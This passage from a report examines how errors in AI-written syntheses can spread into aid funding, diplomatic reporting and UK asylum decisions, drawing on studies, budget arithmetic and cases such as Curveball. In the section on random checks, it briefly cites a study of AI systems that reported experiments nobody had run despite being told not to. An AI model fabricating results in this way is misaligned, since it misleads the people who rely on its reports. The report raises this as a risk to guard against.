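Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both will accept 4 per cent of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 for models' written answers, which would double the share that both accept to 8 per cent.

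Pairing models from different developers did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. Gorbett and colleagues found that this share fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method and rose slightly with another. When they read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. They tested open-weight models on short factual statements, so the rates may differ for country briefs. Their results suggest choosing the second model mainly for its accuracy.

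Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. Using a different type of AI judge may not help either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models tended to be wrong in the same places.

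Adding more judges brings little benefit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, which resembles checking a claim against a passage. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Kohli's formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were right on 90.9 per cent, which still leaves about one error in every eleven items. Kohli drew the items from a collection in which human annotators often disagree, so the models scored lower than they would on plain facts.

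Litvak's pooled result is compatible with this because he counted an error as caught if any system flagged it, whereas Kohli took a majority vote. Pooling finds more errors because it keeps the flags raised by only one model, which a vote discards, but it also leaves more comments to review. A team can therefore let each AI checker add claims to the list for human review, but it should not remove a claim just because several models passed it.

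Gorbett and colleagues also describe a quick test that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It involves asking the model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether more people fled in May than in June and whether fewer people did. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about at least one. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the model is right, because a model can consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

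### Ranking the claims

Whether or not AI has screened a draft, the analysts should start with the claims where a check is likely to prevent the most harm per minute. A rough score is enough:

priority = chance of error × chance that a check reveals it × harm if wrong ÷ minutes needed

The scores below are invented, with harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Claim | Chance of error | Chance a check reveals it | Harm | Minutes | Priority |
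|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of displaced people that the model added up itself | 20% | 90% | 100 | 8 | 2.25 |
| "Most roads in the north are closed" | 15% | 70% | 60 | 6 | 1.05 |
| Quotation from a minister | 5% | 90% | 40 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Governor's denial of an attack, from a Hausa website | 20% | 80% | 60 | 30 | 0.32 |
| Area of the country | 1% | 100% | 2 | 1 | 0.02 |

The governor's denial ranks below the minister's quotation only because it takes half an hour to check, even though it is more likely to be wrong and would do more harm if it were. A team that always followed the scores would keep putting off local-language claims, so it should set aside time for any claim that could change the decision, whatever its score.

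Teams can estimate the chance of error from their own correction records. Broad statements deserve more suspicion than they usually get. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people checked AI-written research papers by hand. In the four papers with comparable counts, they found one error among 559 numbers but five among 150 claims. The wrong claims typically applied a result more widely than the study justified. Those papers reported the systems' own experiments, whereas the numbers in a country brief come from many outside documents and are probably less reliable. But a brief may well overstate its evidence in the same way, for example by writing "most roads in the north" when its sources describe only two roads.

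To see what ranking achieves, suppose a draft has 200 claims and ten errors. Forty of the claims are important, and these contain four of the errors. The analysts have time to check 27 claims, and they recognise every error in the claims they check.

| Use of the 27 checks | Important errors found, on average |
|---|---|
| All at random | 0.5 of 4 |
| All on important claims | 2.7 of 4 |
| 22 on important claims, 5 at random from the rest | 2.2 of 4 |

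Important claims often take longer to check. If each took eight minutes, the analysts could check only 13 or 14 of them, but would still find more than twice as many important errors as by checking claims at random.

The mixed plan finds slightly fewer important errors, but the team needs some random checks because its ranking may be wrong. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes AI-written papers that reported experiments nobody had run, even though the AI had been told not to invent any. These were often secondary analyses, which a reviewer might not check. In a country brief, the equivalent might be a made-up incident in a background paragraph, which a later writer could copy into a summary.

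Five random checks per draft will rarely catch that incident, but across ten drafts a day they add up to 1,000 a month. If 3.75 per cent of the lower-ranked claims are wrong, as in this example, the team can estimate that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. If the error rate rises after a change of model, the ranking needs revising. The random sample should include claims that an AI checker has approved, so that the team can learn what the checker misses. A person or program unconnected with the draft should choose the sample, since authors may avoid the sentences they are least sure of.

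If a team cannot check a decisive claim before the deadline, it should delay publication when checking is likely to prevent more harm than the delay would cause. Suppose an error would do ten times as much harm as a day's delay, and a day of checking would reveal 70 per cent of errors. If the claim has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, checking prevents on average 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.4 times the harm caused by the delay, so the team should wait. If the chance is 5 per cent, the figure falls to 0.35 and the team should publish.

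The harm from delay varies widely. A country note for asylum caseworkers can usually wait a day for a Hausa speaker to check it, but a cholera warning may not be able to wait an hour. Instead of waiting, the team can leave out the doubtful claim, or attribute it to its source and state that nobody has confirmed it. Neither option works if the main recommendation depends on the claim.

A fabrication in the random sample is a reason to hold the whole draft. If only one of a draft's 160 lower-ranked claims were fabricated, five random checks would include it only about 3 per cent of the time, so finding one suggests there are more. The analysts should then check every source in that draft, even if it means issuing fewer documents that day.

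## How errors reach funding decisions

The displacement total ranked first in that example because other people use it in their own calculations. Planners multiply it by a cost per person, OCHA adds the result to the figures from other countries' plans, and donors compare the totals. An error can grow, shrink or disappear at each of these steps.

### From needs to money

Country teams use a shared method, the Joint Intersectoral Analysis Framework (JIAF), to combine estimates from separate sectors such as food, health and water. Specialists in each sector estimate how many people in each district need help and rate the severity from 1 to 5. The *JIAF 2.0 Technical Manual* (2023), published by the IASC, a committee of UN agencies and aid charities, tells teams to take the highest sector figure in each district and then add up the districts. Adding the sectors together would count some people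 more than once, because a family without food may also lack clean water.

Suppose 90,000 people in a district need food, 80,000 need health care and 75,000 need water. The highest figure, 90,000, becomes the district's total number of people in need, which is too low if some of the people who need water have enough food. Using the highest figure also makes mistaken overcounts more likely than undercounts to change the total. If the health specialists halved their figure by mistake, the total would stay at 90,000, but if they put it at 110,000, the total would rise by 20,000.

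Software flags odd figures, for example when the highest sector figure is more than 30 per cent above the second-highest, exceeds 90 per cent of the affected population or has doubled in a year. The specialists must then justify the figure. If they can't persuade their colleagues, the team can use the second-highest figure instead. The mistaken 110,000 is only 22 per cent above the food figure, so the 30 per cent test wouldn't flag it, and it would stand unless a colleague questioned it.

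The table shows how a figure moves from there to a payment. The last column is inferred from what people do at each step and what information they have.

| Step | What happens to the figure | Chance of stopping an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sector estimates | Specialists estimate the people in need in each district | Good: they have the survey data |
| Joint analysis and needs overview | The country team combines the sectors and discusses flags | Good for outliers, poor for plausible errors |
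| Response plan | Planners decide how many people to target and what it will cost | Fair: they may question the target but will seldom recount the people in need |
| Global appeal | OCHA adds up the plans | Poor: it mostly copies their totals |
| Pooled fund | UN officials divide money that several donors have paid in | Fair: they can ask for the evidence behind a request |
| Donor's own choice | Officials choose countries, agencies and projects | Varies: some donors have their own staff or data in the country |

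OCHA staff would most likely use an AI synthesis before the first joint meeting, when they compile background on the crisis and the groups it affects. The double count in the earlier example would probably not get through the joint analysis, which lists each district separately and would count the 300,000 people in the central districts only once. The error could still reach a budget if somebody copied the total of 1.2 million from a brief straight into an appeal or a donor's briefing.

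Once planners have a target, they can calculate the cost almost mechanically. In Cameroon, according to OCHA, they multiplied the number of people they hoped to reach in 2026 by the average cost per person over the previous three years. For 1.8 million people, that came to $308 million, or about $171 each. At that rate, adding 100,000 people to the target would raise the appeal by about $17 million.

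A change in counting rules can have a similar effect. In Burkina Faso, the estimate of people in need for 2026 fell by 25 per cent, to 4.4 million, mainly because the team tightened its criteria and counted only areas with a severity of 3 or higher. Planners cut the target by 16 per cent and the appeal by 17 per cent. OCHA reports some real improvement in water and food, but rising needs in health and nutrition. A synthesis that said only "need fell by 25 per cent" would match its source but greatly overstate the recovery.

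OCHA launched its appeal for 2027 on 7 December 2026. It seeks $37 billion to help 148 million people (Global Issues, *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027*, 2026) of the 234 million in need (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027*, 2026). That averages $250 per person, but the appeal for the Palestinian territories seeks $4.6 billion for about three million people, or more than $1,500 each. Mistakenly adding the same number of people to the target would therefore add about six times as much to the amount requested there as it would on average.

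Donors can pay agencies directly or through a pooled fund, such as the one that allocated $20 million after the fall of El Fasher. Pooled funds release some of their money with less discussion. OCHA reports that over $80 million was ready in advance for "anticipatory action" in West and Central Africa, aid that agencies usually release when a forecast crosses an agreed threshold. A wrong forecast could trigger or block such a payment before anyone reconsidered the evidence.

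### The food insecurity scale

In many plans, the most influential figures come from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale with five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency, and catastrophe or famine. In OCHA's *Somalia HNRP 2026* (2026), the country's needs and response plan, more than 4 million of the 4.8 million people in need are in phase 3 or worse. If the IPC figure were wrong, the plan would carry the mistake into the global appeal, and news reports would copy it from there.

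The scale began in Somalia, where Nicholas Haan, then working for the UN, wanted foreign experts and Somali leaders to agree on the evidence. Haan told CNBC Africa that local involvement made people more willing to accept hard decisions about where aid should go. Analysts still work by consensus. In each country, a group from UN agencies, charities and national institutions meets two to four times a year to agree on how many people in each area are in each phase. The group looks at household surveys on diet and on coping measures such as skipping meals, along with food prices, conflict and weather.

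An area enters phase 3 ("crisis") when at least 20 per cent of its people are in that phase or worse, and IPC guidance then calls for urgent action. A district of 100,000 people would be classified as "stressed" if 19,000 of them were in phase 3 or worse, but as "crisis" if 20,000 were. An error of 1,000 people could therefore matter more in this district than an error of 50,000 in one far above the threshold.

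Group discussion is a good way to catch errors, since someone who knows the district may object to a figure that otherwise looks reasonable. But the groups meet in private, so an outsider who sees an unexpected result cannot easily tell whether the analysts had a good local reason for it.

The JIAF's severity ratings also run from 1 to 5, which makes them easy to confuse with IPC phases. In 2026, planners gave priority to areas with a JIAF severity of 4 or 5. An area normally gets a preliminary rating of 4 only if at least four sectors rate it 4 or worse. If exactly four do, and the water specialists wrongly lower their rating to 3, the whole area may lose its priority even though nobody has changed a headcount. The software can expose the mistake by flagging areas where indicators such as death rates and malnutrition surveys clearly disagree with the preliminary rating, but many areas have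 no recent survey.

People can also lose priority without any error. WFP (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of people in IPC phase 4 in Haiti live outside the priority areas, because hunger is only one of the sectors that determine an area's severity. A synthesis that confused "phase 4" with "severity 4" would wrongly report that these people have priority.

### The double count in a budget

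The numbers in this example are illustrative. They continue the earlier case, in which two agencies' counts overlapped and a synthesis reported 1.2 million displaced people instead of 900,000. Assume that all of them need aid, that planners target 60 per cent, and that aid costs $90 per person:

appeal = people in need × share targeted × cost per person

| | People in need | People targeted | Appeal |
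|---|---|---|---|
| Correct count | 900,000 | 540,000 | $48.6 million |
| With the double count | 1,200,000 | 720,000 | $64.8 million |
| Difference | 300,000 | 180,000 | $16.2 million |

The $16.2 million is only a request. According to WFP, the food sector received 36 per cent of what it asked for in 2025. If donors paid that share of any request, the error would bring in $5.8 million. If they had already decided how much to spend in total, any extra money for this crisis would have to come from another crisis.

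Suppose a donor has $100 million for two crises and divides it in proportion to reported need. The second crisis has 1.1 million people in need, and its count is correct. The first crisis receives:

$100 million × first crisis's reported need ÷ (first crisis's reported need + 1.1 million)

| Reported need in the first crisis | First crisis receives | Second crisis receives |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 (undercount) | $38.9 million | $61.1 million |
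| 900,000 (correct) | $45.0 million | $55.0 million |
| 1,200,000 (double count) | $52.2 million | $47.8 million |

The double count moves about $7.2 million away from the second crisis, enough to help roughly 80,000 people at $90 each. People working on the second crisis would not find the error by checking their own figures, because those figures are correct. If a cautious analyst instead uses only the larger of the two agencies' figures to avoid adding them, the resulting undercount costs the first crisis $6.1 million.

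If assessments overstated need by a third in both crises, a fixed budget divided in proportion to assessed need would still be split the same way. Errors that differ between places distort the split. The amount requested in an appeal, however, rises with any overcount.

Few donors would use such a simple formula, and IASC warns against using JIAF results to rank crises. Reported need alone decides the split in the example, so the same error would usually change a real budget less.

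### Documented overcounts and undercounts

Uganda had a well-documented overcount. The government's register listed 1,444,856 refugees and asylum seekers on 1 March 2018. UNHCR (2018) reported that staff then checked people in person, using fingerprints and other biometric data, and verified 1,092,213 of them. The register was 32 per cent above the verified number, almost the same proportion as in the invented double count.

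Only part of the gap necessarily came from errors in the original count. Relatives said that 34,174 people had gone home, and did not know where another 158,533 were. Some refugees in cities, who received no aid, may not have bothered to attend verification. But 9,481 people had registered more than once, and staff turned away some 35,000 as impersonators or people they had already verified. Officials had not fingerprinted children under five, so families could register the same child repeatedly. The absence of about 97,000 people remained unexplained, and UNHCR called the results preliminary because latecomers had two more months to appear.

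Donors had made the check a condition of continued funding, according to the Daily Monitor's *Government, UN probe finds inflated refugee figures*. The 2018 plan had received only 42 per cent of the money it needed, according to Finn Church Aid's *Verification exercise confirms Uganda hosts Africa's largest refugee population* (2018), a joint statement by charities. If the whole request had depended on the register and had shrunk in proportion to the verified number, the same money would have covered about 56 per cent of it. The overcount may have made the shortage look worse, but correcting it would still have left a large one. None of these accounts shows how much aid went to people who were not there.

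Disputes over famine can be about definitions as well as counts. *Retrospective determination of whether famine existed in Niger, 2005* applied a famine scale to a household survey from that year's food crisis. In four of eight regions, more than 15 per cent of young children were acutely malnourished, which called for an immediate response. But the scale required a rate of 20 per cent for famine, and one death per 10,000 people a day, and neither threshold was reached. A brief that called the crisis a famine would have overstated it, but one that reported only "no famine" could have persuaded a donor to wait.

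The thresholds for the JIAF's most severe phase are higher, at 30 per cent malnutrition or two deaths per 10,000 people a day. A district with 22 per cent malnutrition could therefore meet the older scale's malnutrition threshold but fall well short of the newer one. A brief that compares the two periods has to name the scale each time.

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Michelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that IPC groups underestimate the number of people facing acute hunger. The paper uses the survey indicators that the groups had for 1,849 area assessments in 15 countries. A simple average of those indicators put 293.1 million people in phase 3 or worse, while the groups had agreed on 226.9 million, which would mean that they missed more than one in five. Donors often suspect aid agencies of inflating hunger figures to attract money, and this was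 a common concern in the paper's interviews with more than 20 decision-makers and analysts.

In a second test, covering 9,394 assessments, Michelson and colleagues found 46 per cent more areas just below the 20 per cent threshold than a smooth distribution would predict, and fewer than expected above it. If analysts were inflating figures to win aid, an unusual number of areas would fall just above the threshold. However, Michelson's team roughly estimates that more than nine tenths of the undercount arises away from the threshold.

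*Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, a UC Santa Barbara news release about the research, reports that 66.2 million people could go uncounted. The IPC assessed some populations in the sample more than once, so this total counts some people more than once. The ratio of one in five is safer to cite.

Even that ratio depends on the estimate used for comparison, because nobody knows the true number of hungry people. A simple average treats every indicator as equally good, although local analysts may know that one of them is misleading. Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* reports that the indicators generally correlate very weakly, even when they are meant to measure similar things. Michelson and colleagues left out each indicator in turn and still found an undercount, which suggests that no single indicator was responsible. But one survey usually supplies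 all the indicators, so a bad sample could distort them together. When the researchers used the indicator showing the worst conditions in each area instead of the average, the total rose to 488.2 million.

The results are strong evidence that IPC groups do not routinely exaggerate, but weaker evidence of how many people they miss. The undercount was larger where indicators disagreed more. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks the groups fear accusations of exaggeration and choose lower figures when in doubt. The team found no undercount for phase 4 and above, where the guidance is clearer.

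This also matters for automating the process. A tool that simply averaged the indicators would have raised the count in this sample by 29 per cent with no change in hunger. Unless the agency recalculated earlier years the same way, donors would see a sharp rise in hunger that had not happened.

Totals can leave out places without data. The World Bank (2026) describes a report on food crises in which 18 of 65 selected countries and territories had no usable figures for acute food insecurity. It estimates that about 44 million people in those countries lived in crisis-affected areas in 2025.

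### What weakens the effect

Most appeals are so underfunded that a wrong estimate of the number of people in need may make little difference to what agencies receive. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Millions in need will not get aid unless global solidarity revived* (2025) reports that agencies sought $44 billion for 2025 and had received $12 billion by early December. Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026) reports that UNHCR had raised $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for 2026 when it lowered its request for 2027 to $7.1 billion. Displacement was still close to its record high. If planners set targets based on the money they expect, adding 300,000 people to the estimate may not increase the appeal.

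Some errors do more harm when funding is scarce. When agencies can help only the worst-affected areas, a wrong severity rating can decide whether a district gets any aid. In a well-funded year, the same district might have received help either way.

Donors also follow their own priorities. Many earmark their money, specifying the country or project before anyone compares needs. If earmarks had already allocated half of the $100 million in the example according to the correct figures, the double count would move only $3.6 million. By 24 June 2026, the plans for Niger, Burkina Faso, Afghanistan and Mali had received between 15 and 18.4 per cent of the money they required, according to NRC's *Alarming lack of funding for lifesaving aid in 2026* (2026). In the same release, reposted by DevelopmentAid (2026), NRC's head, Jan Egeland, urged governments to give according to need instead of geopolitical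 interest and praised Sweden for doing so. Giving according to need would be fairer, but a donor who follows need closely is also more exposed to a wrong needs figure than one who has already chosen a country.

Independent data can expose an error before donors release funds. *A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset* brings together IPC phases, FEWS NET's classifications and WFP's monitoring for individual areas, so a donor can look for places where they disagree. Agreement is less informative because the IPC and WFP figures may rest on the same survey. WFP's figures in the dataset measure diet and coping strategies, and IPC groups commonly use the same kinds of indicator.

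Revisions limit how long a mistake lasts. The IASC advises country teams to review their analysis during the year, because they publish it on a fixed annual schedule and it may quickly go out of date. A correction in June can change the budget for the second half of the year, but it will rarely recover money that an agency has already spent elsewhere.

### Errors by AI

None of the works cited here identifies an allocation that an AI error changed. The Uganda and Niger cases both predate today's chat assistants, and the IPC research does not attribute the undercount to AI. A wrong figure from an AI could plausibly lead to a wrong payment, because wrong figures from people can, but that does not show how often it happens.

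To prove that an AI error affected a funding decision, an investigator would need a draft or log showing that the AI introduced the wrong figure, and documents tracing that figure to the decision. The log may not exist if someone used a personal account or if the system deletes its records after a month. The figure may be impossible to trace if a planner typed it into a spreadsheet without its source. The investigator would also have to show that officials relied on the figure, which would be difficult if they considered a dozen others and discussed the choice in private.

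Even with all those records, someone would have to estimate what the donor would have paid if the figure had been right. After the fall of El Fasher, for example, donors might have sent money to Tawila regardless of what was in the reports. A shift of $7 million would also be hard to notice in the totals when a country's appeal can fall by 17 per cent in one year, as Burkina Faso's did, largely because of new criteria.

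Undercounts would be especially hard to find. Staff can look for the people named on an inflated register, as they did in Uganda, but there is no such list of people missing from an estimate. Investigators responding to donors' suspicions are also more likely to look for inflated figures than for people nobody counted.

Fund managers could make such cases easier to detect by recording the needs figures they used for each allocation, where each figure came from and how much weight they gave it. If a figure later proved wrong, they could redo the calculation with the correct one. In the illustrative case, that would take a few minutes and show that the second crisis was owed $7.2 million.

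## How errors reach diplomatic and asylum decisions

Diplomats and asylum officials rely more often on statements, such as "soldiers are detaining worshippers", than on totals. Planners who find a wrong total can redo the calculation, but a wrong statement is harder to correct because everyone who repeats it can change its meaning slightly.

### One claim in five documents

The example below is again set in the fictional district of Orsa. Each author after the first has read only the document in the row above.

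| Document | What the author writes | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Local news website, 3 March | A resident said soldiers may have detained about 30 worshippers on 1 March | – |
| Embassy cable, 6 March | Local media report that soldiers detained about 30 worshippers on 1 March | The information came from one resident, who was unsure |
| AI synthesis for a ministerial brief, 10 March | The embassy reports that soldiers detained 30 worshippers in Orsa this month | The embassy was repeating a news website |
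| Human rights report, the next January | Soldiers carried out mass detentions of worshippers in Orsa | The date, the number and the embassy |
| Asylum guidance, the next June | The authorities detain worshippers in Orsa | There was only one reported incident |

A checker who compared the guidance with the human rights report would find only a slight exaggeration. The checker would have to go back to the website to discover that the only source was one unsure resident. A language model wrote only one of the five documents in this example, but people or models could have written any of them.

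A warning can be lost over several rewrites even when each author is careful. If a resident's doubt passes through four rewrites, and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that it remains after all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent.

A lack of information can also turn into a claim. "The embassy has received no reports of detentions" may only mean that nobody from the embassy has visited Orsa. A later author could shorten this to "there are no reports of detentions", and the next could change that to "the authorities do not detain worshippers". This error would harm asylum applicants, whereas the one in the table would help them.

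The consequences depend on who uses the claim. A minister might raise the detentions in a phone call and embarrass the embassy. Officials who write travel advice may warn people to avoid Orsa even if they doubt the claim, because people could die if they leave out a real danger. A sanctions file has to connect a named commander to the detentions, and in Britain and the EU that commander can challenge the sanctions in court, so government lawyers have reason to look for the original source. Asylum guidance has the widest effect, since caseworkers apply it to everyone in the group.

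Circular reporting makes the claim look stronger. Suppose a caseworker starts out thinking that there is a 20 per cent chance that the detentions happened, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that a report like this is three times as likely to appear if they happened as if they did not. The caseworker should then multiply the odds by three for each independent report:

new odds = 0.25 × 3ⁿ

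One report raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 43 per cent. Three independent reports raise them to 6.75, or 87 per cent. But if the human rights report, a newspaper and a charity all took the claim from the same cable, they count as one report (n = 1), and the probability is only 43 per cent.

Embassy reports can be less independent of news coverage than they look. In the article *Transforming Diplomatic Productivity*, Crocker, a former American commercial diplomat, describes a "time-honored but questionable practice" of translating news articles and sending them to Washington with a little commentary. An official who reads both the cable and the newspaper may count one article as two sources. Crocker has often heard officers complain that cables contain little more than they could find online.

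### Curveball

The same thing happened with real documents before the Iraq war. An Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball. The main official account is the *Report to the President* (2005), by a commission that President George W. Bush appointed to investigate American intelligence on such weapons. Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led the commission.

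The Germans gave American officials almost no direct access to Curveball. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) turned the German interview records into almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001, but did not establish whether Curveball was reliable.

American analysts then became more certain with little new evidence. In December 2000, they reported that a single credible source said Iraq had produced biological agents, but cautioned that they could not confirm it. In October 2001, the CIA judged in a report that Iraq was still producing them. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint assessment of all American intelligence agencies, stated outright that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons.

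The estimate also drew on other informants, which made the claim seem independently supported. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and both the estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003 used it. The commission also criticised the president's daily intelligence briefs for giving the impression, through repetition, of "many corroborating reports where in fact there were very few sources".

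In autumn 2002 a German official told a CIA officer that Curveball might be making things up, but Powell did not hear of this before his speech. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

Much of this could also happen with AI. A model that summarized the 100 reports might well treat them as 100 separate pieces of evidence, and it would miss the fabrication notice if the retrieval software did not fetch it. A source log that traced every claim to its original informant would help with both problems.

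Other parts of the Curveball case do not apply to AI-written assessments. Curveball lied, and analysts could not question him or easily check his story, whereas a checker can often expose an AI's fabrication in minutes by looking for the source it cites. Analysts also already believed that Iraq had these weapons, and better summaries would not have stopped them from explaining away satellite images of a wall that blocked the trucks' supposed route.

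Curveball's claims clearly became part of the case for war, but it's much less clear that the war depended on them. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. On the eve of Powell's speech, a CIA official wrote that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said, according to an email the Senate's intelligence committee published in 2004.

### Diplomats' arguments about AI reporting

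The May–June 2026 issue of the American diplomats' professional magazine carried several articles about AI. In one of them, Crocker mainly argues that software should read the local press so that diplomats can spend their time meeting people. Diplomats can change posts as often as every two years, and what they know about their contacts usually leaves with them, so an AI agent could also question an officer after a meeting and file the answers.

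One of Crocker's sample questions for the agent to ask an officer is whether other countries are "getting involved in supporting unrest" over a mining investment. An officer whose contact never mentioned foreign involvement might speculate in reply, and a later reader could mistake the speculation for something the contact said. Nobody could check it against a document, because the conversation exists only in the officer's memory. The agent would do better to ask what the contact said about the unrest.

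*AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats* (Siddiqui, 2026) gives the strongest example in favour of using AI. In 2013, Siddiqui's team in Baghdad warned the National Security Council that foreign fighters were entering Iraq. Iraqi and Syrian media were covering this, but most international media were not, and officials in Washington assumed that Iraq was becoming more stable. Siddiqui, who has been an American diplomat for more than 20 years, thinks AI that collected and translated local reports could have produced a clearer warning sooner.

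That seems likely, although the team did get its warning to the White House, so inattention may have been as much of a problem as a lack of information. In early 2021 Siddiqui worked in a unit that used AI to map disinformation networks targeting Afghanistan. The unit found an 800 per cent surge in coordinated messages, but "institutional resistance" blocked its proposed response.

In Britain, by contrast, Siddiqui met hundreds of people before the Brexit referendum, and many were frustrated about migration from the EU, a concern the London press rarely reflected. Even an accurate AI summary of the newspapers would have missed it. The embassy used what it had heard to warn State Department leaders to prepare for the economic and political effects.

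Siddiqui also fears that relying too much on automated systems will weaken diplomats' analytical instincts and institutional memory. In an interview in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the defence technology writer Kelsey Atherton says AI's authoritative tone may lead diplomats to think their information is more complete and accurate than it is. These are opinions, but they partly fit the earlier experiment in which medical specialists who were given automatic suggestions overlooked more conditions.

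Diplomats also might not get the extra time for meetings. Kruchoski accepts the common criticism that bureaucracies respond to saved time by asking for more reports, but he thinks managers can choose not to do this. He also notes that diplomats do not use their self-built tools for high-stakes work. That is reassuring only if nobody copies the output into a document that others use for a serious decision.

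The Belfer Center warns that foreign services that are slow to adopt AI will lose influence, and recommends that promotion depend partly on using it successfully. The effect would depend heavily on how managers defined success. Crocker wants AI to grade reports and to tell an officer when a report merely rehashes the local newspaper, which would help against circular reporting. But he also suggests giving higher grades to reports that later reports cite more often, which would have given Curveball's claims very high grades until the CIA withdrew them.

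### The Home Office tools after the pilots

Britain has gone furthest in giving AI summaries to people who make life-changing decisions. The Home Office gave its country policy search tool to all asylum decision-makers by July 2025. The interview summary tool went into operation on 27 April 2026, according to Norris.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) criticises the search tool for producing "summaries of summaries". Home Office researchers condense reports into a country note, and the tool then condenses the note. The reports may themselves be summaries of interviews, so a caseworker could be reading the third successive summary of what a witness said. The notes are also slow to change, so the tool can give an outdated answer even if it copies a note perfectly.

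Each extra layer of summary creates another chance to lose a date or a caveat. But the country notes have footnotes and go through review, so a tool limited to them is less exposed to propaganda websites than an open web search. A caseworker who opens the note can also recover much of what the tool left out. The risk depends largely on how often caseworkers open the notes, and the Home Office has published no figure for this.

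In March 2026 three barristers set out the legal objections in the opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned. Decision-makers must consider all the material facts, both in the applicant's account and in the information about the country. The two tools write new text instead of just pointing to existing text, so they may filter out something crucial. From this the barristers draw several conclusions:

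- If a caseworker relies on a summary that left out relevant evidence, the decision may be unlawful because the caseworker failed to consider that evidence.
- A decision based on a false statement in a summary may rest on a material error of fact.
- The Home Office has a duty to make proper enquiries about the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions and possible bias.
- Fairness requires it to tell applicants about the AI and show them the summaries.

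The last argument applies most strongly to interview summaries, because applicants know what they said and can correct mistakes. Few applicants could spot an error in a summary of a country note, though their lawyers might. *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, from EIN, a news service for immigration lawyers, quotes the barristers' view that failing to inform applicants "is likely to be unlawful". The opinion is legal argument for a campaign group and does not bind the government.

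The government replied that AI "will not decide asylum claims", according to *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, an Independent article reposted by Newswav. That only partly answers the objection, which is mainly about what caseworkers read before they decide. In April, Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read "all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant". If they do, an omission from an interview summary should matter much less. But the wording does not clearly cover country notes, which are not specific to one claimant. Norris also said caseworkers had received comprehensive training on the search tool but had no standard operating procedure for using it.

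A human reviewer is a weaker safeguard when new or rushed. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by the independent inspector of borders and immigration (ICIBI), found both problems among asylum decision-makers. Between April 2024 and May 2025, they left at an annual rate of 42 per cent, typically after about 11 months in the job. Of the 262 decision-makers who answered a survey, 84 per cent believed that senior managers put quantity before quality.

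The target was for 75 per cent of decisions to reach the top two quality grades, and no core decision-making unit was meeting it. Inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of decisions reached those grades in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office's own figure was 62 per cent. An internal team examined 47 decisions to grant protection and found that 37 lacked enough evidence. Quality problems can therefore lead to wrong grants as well as wrong refusals. The inspectors attribute these problems to recruitment, training and pressure to work fast, and do not blame AI.

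The interview tool did worse in its first checks in live use than in the pilot. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office experts sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Twenty-two per cent failed a first review, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second review failed that too. Those 30 are 15 per cent of the sample, compared with the 9 per cent that specialists removed in the pilot.

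If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true share that would fail the first review is probably between 17 and 28 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But nobody has published how the experts chose the summaries or what counted as a failure, and the pilot may have used a more lenient standard.

The sample was about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases. Almost all summaries therefore reached caseworkers without the screening used in the pilot, so the pilot's finding on decision quality no longer applies. If 15 per cent of all summaries would have failed the second review, about 10,000 faulty ones reached caseworkers in those months. The number that affected a decision is unknown, because a caseworker who read the transcript could have ignored the mistake.

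Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the investigation behind these figures, goes too far when it says there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries. Checking 203 of them is some assurance, though far too little to protect individual applicants. The search tool, which summarises country information, now has even less. In April the minister said that experts were still testing it, but EIN reports that his successor confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. The Home Office has therefore ended the work most likely to produce an error rate for the tool.

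The inspectorate may investigate the Home Office's AI asylum tools. In October, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) cited WIRED's report that the inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for 2027. The inspectorate had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one tool, evidently the search tool, "were varied". The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations.

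### Court rulings

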